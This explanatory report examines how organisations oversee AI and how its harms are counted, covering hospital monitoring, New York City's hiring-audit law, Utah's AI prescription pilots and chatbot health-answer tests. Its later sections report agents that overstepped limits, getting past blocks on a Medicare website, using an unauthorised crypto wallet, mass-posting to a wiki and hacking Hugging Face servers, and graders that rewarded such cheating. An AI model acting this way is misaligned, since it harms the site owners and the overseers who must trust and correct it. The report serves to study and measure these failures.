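Independent hospitals reported far fewer checks than hospitals in a larger system, and the difference is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in a system and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

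But independent hospitals also use much less AI. In 2024, 37% of them used predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. Combined with the answers on monitoring, these figures imply that about 23% of all independent hospitals and 33% of all system hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of it. A patient may therefore be more likely to encounter poorly monitored AI in a system hospital.

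### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who use it to have an independent auditor compare its results by sex and race every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software.

The main measure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio can still comply.

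For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may have sent notices by email, and others may have decided that the law does not apply to them. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters' opinions count for more than the software's output. Outsiders can't check this, so they can't count the employers that don't comply. The researchers call this "null compliance".

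Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. It could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost more than the largest fine under the law, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

A longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law's scope.

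The published audits can also hide problems, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex, and the tool had rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

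The best evidence of poor performance concerns the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

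The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Even a working hotline would have helped only applicants who knew that software had scored them. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better.

This is a performance gap on the regulator's part. For most employers, the evidence is too weak to show whether there is a gap.

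### Businesses

The research company Fifth Quadrant runs government-sponsored surveys of Australian organisations' AI practices. For its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), 418 managers with influence over AI strategy reported which of 45 practices their organisation had adopted, in an online survey in April and May 2025. Their organisations all had at least 20 employees and used AI or were introducing it.

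The company later turned the survey into an online self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports the results and concludes that commitment is "running ahead of control".

| Practice | 2025 survey | Later self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Set up a risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
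| Robust processes for monitoring systems in use | 33% | 20% |
| Recourse for members of the public whom AI harms | 30% | 21% |
| Specific oversight of autonomous or self-learning AI | 23% | 17% |

The self-assessment supports that conclusion, but the 2025 survey doesn't, because fewer of its organisations had engaged their leaders than had set up monitoring. The wording on monitoring differs somewhat between the two reports, but the difference in samples probably matters more. An organisation that chooses to assess its own responsibility is likely to have a leader who cares about the subject.

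The two groups did different things to reach similar average scores, 43 and 44 out of 100. This weakens Fifth Quadrant's reading of the similar scores as a sign that the self-assessment represents the country fairly. The groups were more alike on autonomous systems, since few organisations in either group had specific oversight for them. These systems include some of the AI agents that AI companies sell to businesses while publishing little evidence of their safety.

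The scores also exaggerate what organisations have done. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has adopted and one for each it only plans to adopt. One that planned to adopt every practice but had adopted none would score 50 out of 100, which Fifth Quadrant classes as "Implementing".

In the 2025 survey, 58% of managers rated their organisation at least eight out of ten for how well it ensured human control over AI, but only 37% said it had adopted mechanisms that let a person intervene in AI decisions. At least a fifth of the managers therefore gave a high rating without having such a mechanism. The least common of all 45 practices was checking a supplier's performance claims before using its model (21%), although some organisations may not have needed to.

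American companies publish little about their oversight of AI. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an August 2026 review of 1,002 of the largest US-based companies. Just Capital, which rates companies on issues that matter to the public, looked for nine kinds of disclosure about AI and found none at 498 companies. About 26% disclosed that their board oversees AI, and 14% had published a policy that mentions human oversight. Board oversight was the only disclosure at 119 companies.

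These results fit the idea that leadership comes before practical safeguards, but they cover only what companies disclose. A company may find it easier to mention its board in an annual report than to describe how its staff check a chatbot. A published policy on human oversight also reveals little unless it specifies what the human does.

### What "a human reviews it" can mean

An organisation can truthfully say that humans review its AI's decisions under very different arrangements.

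| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Every output, before anyone acts on it | A hurried reviewer may approve almost anything |
| Review afterwards | Every output, after it has taken effect | Some harm may already have happened |
| Sampling | A fraction of outputs | The reviewer never sees most individual mistakes |
| Complaints only | Outputs that someone has questioned | People do not complain about mistakes they cannot see |

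Approval in advance offers the most protection, but only if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree. A doctor who approves 100 prescriptions in an hour has 36 seconds for each.

Sampling is better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose an AI system makes the same mistake in 5% of cases, and a reviewer who would recognise it checks 100 cases at random. The chance of missing it is less than 1%. If the mistake occurs in one case in 1,000, that chance rises to about 90%.

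Whether complaints are enough depends on who notices a mistake. A patient will probably notice a rash from a new cream, but a rejected job applicant usually has no way of knowing that software misread their CV.

The people who told KPMG that human override would make them more willing to trust AI may have pictured any of these arrangements, since even a complaints desk can correct some decisions. But someone who imagined a doctor reading every prescription would be disappointed if the doctor read only a sample.

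### Utah's AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

Human review becomes lighter in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

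1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a physician.

Other accounts differ in the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, so it would end at about the 600th patient.

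The share of prescriptions that physicians review falls as the number of patients grows. The table assumes that each patient receives one prescription, that the second stage ends with the 500th patient and that physicians review exactly 10% of prescriptions after that. It excludes the extra reviews of side effects and referred cases. For N patients, where N is above 500, the share reviewed is (500 + 0.1 × (N − 500)) ÷ N.

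| Patients so far | Approved in advance | Reviewed at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 14.5% |

If the second stage ended with the 600th patient, physicians would review 64% of the first 1,000 prescriptions but only about 15% of the first 10,000. The pilot may never reach 10,000, because the first two stages must together last at least 12 weeks, and Nolla would then need almost 240 new patients a week for the rest of the year.

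A 10% sample has the advantage of growing with the number of prescriptions. At 240 prescriptions a week, physicians would review 24. If they still reviewed 24 after prescriptions grew tenfold, they would be reviewing only 1%.

Before each new stage, Nolla must meet safety targets and get written approval from the state. The targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so the agreement target is not very demanding. If physicians would disagree with 5% of prescriptions in the third stage, or 50 in every 1,000, the sample would include about five of those 50. Many of these disagreements might be harmless, such as a preference for another cream.

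The second target can reveal frequent serious harm but not rare harm. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious reaction, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500.

Patients also have weekly check-ins and can message a physician at any time, so the third stage combines sampling with a complaints system. The company sends the state monthly reports.

The state's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Liability was the safeguard that Americans chose most often in Anthropic's survey. The contract waives only state rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed federal approval before the pilot began.

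### Whether light oversight suits low-risk uses

Nolla says acne is a good place to start because it is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". Reviewing every prescription would take up doctors' time, and Fadul argues that dermatologists should spend that time on patients with melanoma rather than on basic acne. Some of Nolla's patients might otherwise wait months for an appointment or get no treatment.

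This argument is strong in the case of mild acne. A cream from an approved list is unlikely to cause lasting harm, the patient can stop using it, and most problems will be visible. The main danger may be that the system mistakes something more serious for acne.

The argument weakens as the pilot expands. Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record with acne cream would be little evidence about any of these, so each would need its own period of full review.

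Utah has already had this dispute over a riskier use. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The pilot covers only patients on stable treatment and excludes higher-risk drugs and drugs that need regular laboratory tests, according to Medical Economics (2026). Doctronic argues that delaying renewals is dangerous too, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills may have a stroke.

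In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

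Early results suggest that full review was still useful. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, but 91% agreement would not meet the target Nolla has to reach.

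Two accounts of how Doctronic's system is reviewed count the first 250 cases differently. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then review about 10% at random. The second version is much safer, because a system that handles blood pressure pills well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

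Both pilots at least define in advance which uses count as low-risk. The surveys of hospitals and businesses don't separate low-risk uses from others in their figures on safeguards. Chang and colleagues report hospitals' uses of AI separately from their checks, so their figures don't show whether a hospital that monitors only some of its models has left out its scheduling software or its sepsis warnings. About 92% of hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' health. Combined with the answers on monitoring, this means that at least a third of hospitals with predictive AI had such a model and did not report monitoring most of their models.

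The Australian percentages likewise describe each organisation as a whole, and Just Capital counted general policies. New York's law is specific to one important use, but whether it applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool, regardless of what an applicant could lose.

Light oversight may therefore be sensible in many of these organisations, but their answers don't show where. The hospital survey could show this if it included a separate question about monitoring for each use it already lists.

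## Recorded incidents and measured rates of harm

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, but nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from them. After one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare website in June, the company took almost three months to tell the government. Researchers have measured error rates for health chatbots. In a 2026 test, about half of 250 answers were problematic, although the researchers had chosen questions likely to produce bad answers.

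### Why a count is not a rate

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by the number of times one could have happened. Aviation regulators can calculate this rate because crashes are hard to hide and airlines record their flights. With AI, outsiders usually know about only some of the harmful events and don't know how many times the systems were used.

The table compares two hypothetical developers over a year.

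| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks its agents carried out | 100 million | 10 million |
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 20 |
| Incidents the company found | 40 | 5 |
| Incidents it published | 40 | 2 |
| True rate per 10 million tasks | 5 | 20 |

Developer A has published 20 times as many incidents as Developer B, yet a task is four times as likely to go wrong at B. Adjusting for the number of tasks would still make B look safer, with two published incidents per 10 million tasks to A's four. A fair comparison would also require knowing how thoroughly each company searched for incidents and how many it withheld.

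On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, along with six reports. A month later there were 19, largely because the company was looking through old records and publishing what it found. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September.

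### What OpenAI disclosed

In the cases Forlini describes, an agent typically had a legitimate task, met an obstacle and got round it without permission. One downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical".

OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). One incident can affect several organisations, and OpenAI may have notified some of them about events it has not written up, so it is unclear how many separate incidents the two figures represent.

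OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That figure allows a rough estimate of the rate of incidents. If there were two billion runs, 19 cases would be about one in 105 million runs, and 100 affected organisations would be one for every 20 million. But an agent can only break into a website if it can reach the internet. If 1% of the runs had that access, 19 cases would be about one in a million of those runs. The two billion and the 1% are guesses, and the rate differs a hundredfold depending on whether one counts all runs or only those with internet access. None of these rates would describe the agents that customers use, because the runs were for training and testing.

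In early October OpenAI was also still searching about 50 petabytes of data, using AI models on some 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Automated searches like this produce false alarms as well as discoveries. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's customer guide to a monitoring feature, warns that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 100,000 would produce 20,000 false alarms in two billion runs. A count of flags would therefore be even harder to interpret than a count of confirmed cases.

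Outsiders found some of the activity before OpenAI disclosed it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Depending on whether a tally counts episodes or unauthorised posts, it would record one incident here or about 17,000.

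The researchers later found activity from before and after the period their first report covered. In one case, the agents used passcodes that other people had left exposed online to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database" and had only got round restrictions on automated visitors. A fair count of incidents would have to separate such cases from serious break-ins.

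Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have had such incidents. Both have said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. This is some evidence that no such access occurred, but its strength depends on how well Anthropic searched.

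### Three months to report the Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent sent requests to a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked the requests, the agent found a way in and retrieved files that were not public, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The dates in the table come from that press conference and from the emails and text messages that Information Age describes.

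| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
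| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI took up to 54 to notice what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then chose not to tell the agency for at least 29 days. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information.

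The email went to a public mailbox for security tip-offs, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The government then took another eight days to inform the Prime Minister's office. These delays were short compared with OpenAI's, but they show that a rule requiring prompt reports would also need to specify who receives them.

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The case is public because OpenAI searched its files and reported what it found, though late. Treating companies harshly when they disclose incidents could discourage others from searching. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem, because companies would also face a penalty for staying silent. Australia is considering such a duty for AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. Without that duty, the gap in standards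 explains most of the delay, although OpenAI admits that its response "was not good enough".

The company has since gone from taking weeks to tell people about incidents to taking days, but it still takes months to find old ones. On 29 September it discovered that agents had accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June. It told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*.

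The direct harm from the Medicare breach seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed any individual's medical records. Marles also said that the system had "not been in any way compromised", which goes too far, since OpenAI itself says the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

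### Incident databases and lawsuits

Databases of AI incidents cover many more companies and kinds of harm than one developer's disclosures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects events from news reports and classifies them as incidents, in which harm happened, or hazards, in which it could have. An entry of 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the attack on the model repository during OpenAI's internal testing as an incident because an AI malfunction led directly to it.

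An AI system wrote the July summary of the attack, and the page warns that the summary does not represent the OECD's official views. It mentions a security breach in which nobody stole customer data. A month later, OpenAI's technical report added that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Anyone relying on the July summary would probably have underestimated the severity of the attack.

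A database built from news reports also misses incidents until they are disclosed. A researcher who counted the incidents of June 2026 at the end of that month would have missed the Medicare breach and most of OpenAI's other cases. Small failures may never appear, because a newspaper is far more likely to write about OpenAI than about a housing assistant that misinforms one tenant. The databases can show which kinds of harm have happened at least once, but they are much less useful for showing whether AI is becoming safer.

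Lawsuits can bring out internal documents that a company would never publish, but they start as one side's account. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. A claim about causation isn't a finding until a court has examined the evidence, and many cases never get that far. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families, which leaves the question of cause in those cases undecided.

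The allegation that OpenAI broke the law in the Medicare case is also unproven. Some experts have called for charges against the company, and the Australian government's taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted the unauthorised access and apologised for it, but this was not an admission of a crime.

### Conversations that show signs of crisis

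OpenAI has published one set of figures as a share of all users. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

These rates measure distress among users, not how often the chatbot caused or worsened it. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT for help. Measuring harm would require knowing how often the chatbot responded badly and what happened to the users afterwards.

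In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower, but even a rate of 1% would affect 12,000 people a week.

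### Health answers

In the 2026 test of health answers, Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, and colleagues asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek the same 50 questions. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all subjects that attract misinformation. Two experts on each subject used fixed criteria to rate the answers, 250 in all, as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. The title of Medical Brief's report on the results, *Poll shows 50% of AI health query answers are problematic*, is misleading because the 50% came from these ratings, not a poll.

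About half the answers fell into the two problematic groups. Tiller describes a problematic answer as one that could cause harm if followed. The chatbots also expressed little doubt, declining to answer only twice and offering few warnings.

The effective sample is smaller than 250 answers, because the five chatbots answered the same 50 questions and may well have had trouble with the same ones. If all 250 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. In the worst case, the effective sample is 50 and the margin is about 14 points.

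The choice of questions matters more than the margin of error. The researchers wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, such as a request for alternative therapies that are "better than chemotherapy". Suppose that such questions make up 5% of what people ask, and that chatbots give problematic answers to half of them and to 2% of all other questions. The overall share of problematic answers would then be 4.4%. If such questions made up 30%, it would be 16.4%. No published figure shows which of these hypothetical mixes is closer to real use.

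Real use differs from the test in other ways too. The researchers asked each question once, but a user can reply, and a second answer may correct the first or make it worse. They used free versions of the chatbots, some already out of date on publication, and Tiller expects newer paid versions to do better. But a real patient may leave out an important symptom, and Ayman Ali, a doctor and AI researcher at Duke Health who was not involved in the study, says chatbots are not good at asking the questions that would reveal it. A test with complete, well-formed questions would not detect that failure.

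The test is therefore good evidence that these chatbots could give bad advice on disputed subjects, but it does not reliably measure how often ordinary users receive such advice.

Even a low error rate in chatbots' health answers would affect many people. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34%, or roughly 90 million people, used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A wrongly reassuring answer could delay treatment for people in that last group.

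Among people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not very or not at all helpful. But people usually ask because they do not know the answer, so they may find a wrong one helpful. A doctor could correct it, but many users do not consult one. In a poll by the health non-profit KFF, cited by Medical Brief, 42% of adults who had used AI for physical health and 58% of those who had used it for mental health had not followed up with a doctor or other professional. Some of them probably had questions too minor to need a doctor.

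In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only in real use, and proposes finding them by analysing how users respond. This approach is promising and should work well when users can see the problem, as a programmer can when code fails to run, but it will work less well when users are satisfied with a bad answer, as when a patient thanks a chatbot for bad advice.

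General chatbots are not approved as medical devices, so their makers have not had to show a regulator how often the chatbots' health answers are wrong. They do not have to meet anything like the agreement target that Utah set for Nolla's acne prescriptions. Many people use a chatbot for diagnosis even if its developer says it is not sold for that purpose.

### Whether lighter oversight leads to more harm

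Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent that broke into the Medicare website was an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. It is reasonable to suspect that the missing safeguards contributed, but the case shows only that lighter oversight and an incident occurred together. Internal models may also be more capable than public ones, and OpenAI was running a huge number of them on tasks meant to be hard for them. Any of these differences could have produced more incidents. Isolating the effect of safeguards would require comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without them.

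There is better evidence that weak checks could cause misbehaviour by rewarding it during training. An automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In the hospital bed data case, the grader did not consistently mark down answers that the agent had obtained by getting round the website's controls, and it accepted some as correct. Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argues that OpenAI's agents probably learned to cheat from such rewards. This explanation fits how training works, but it remains an inference because nobody has published an experiment showing that better grading would have prevented these particular incidents.

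Evidence from deployers is weaker still. Physicians in Utah rejected some of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, but nobody knows how many patients would have been harmed without their review. The surveys of hospitals and businesses covered safeguards but not injuries. Comparing reported errors between organisations could be misleading, because a hospital that monitors its AI closely will find more mistakes than one that does not.

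After the incidents, OpenAI tightened its security, cut off models' access to the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such runs. If it reports fewer incidents next year, outsiders won't know which change caused the drop. If it reports more, the reason may be that the wider monitoring is catching incidents it used to miss.
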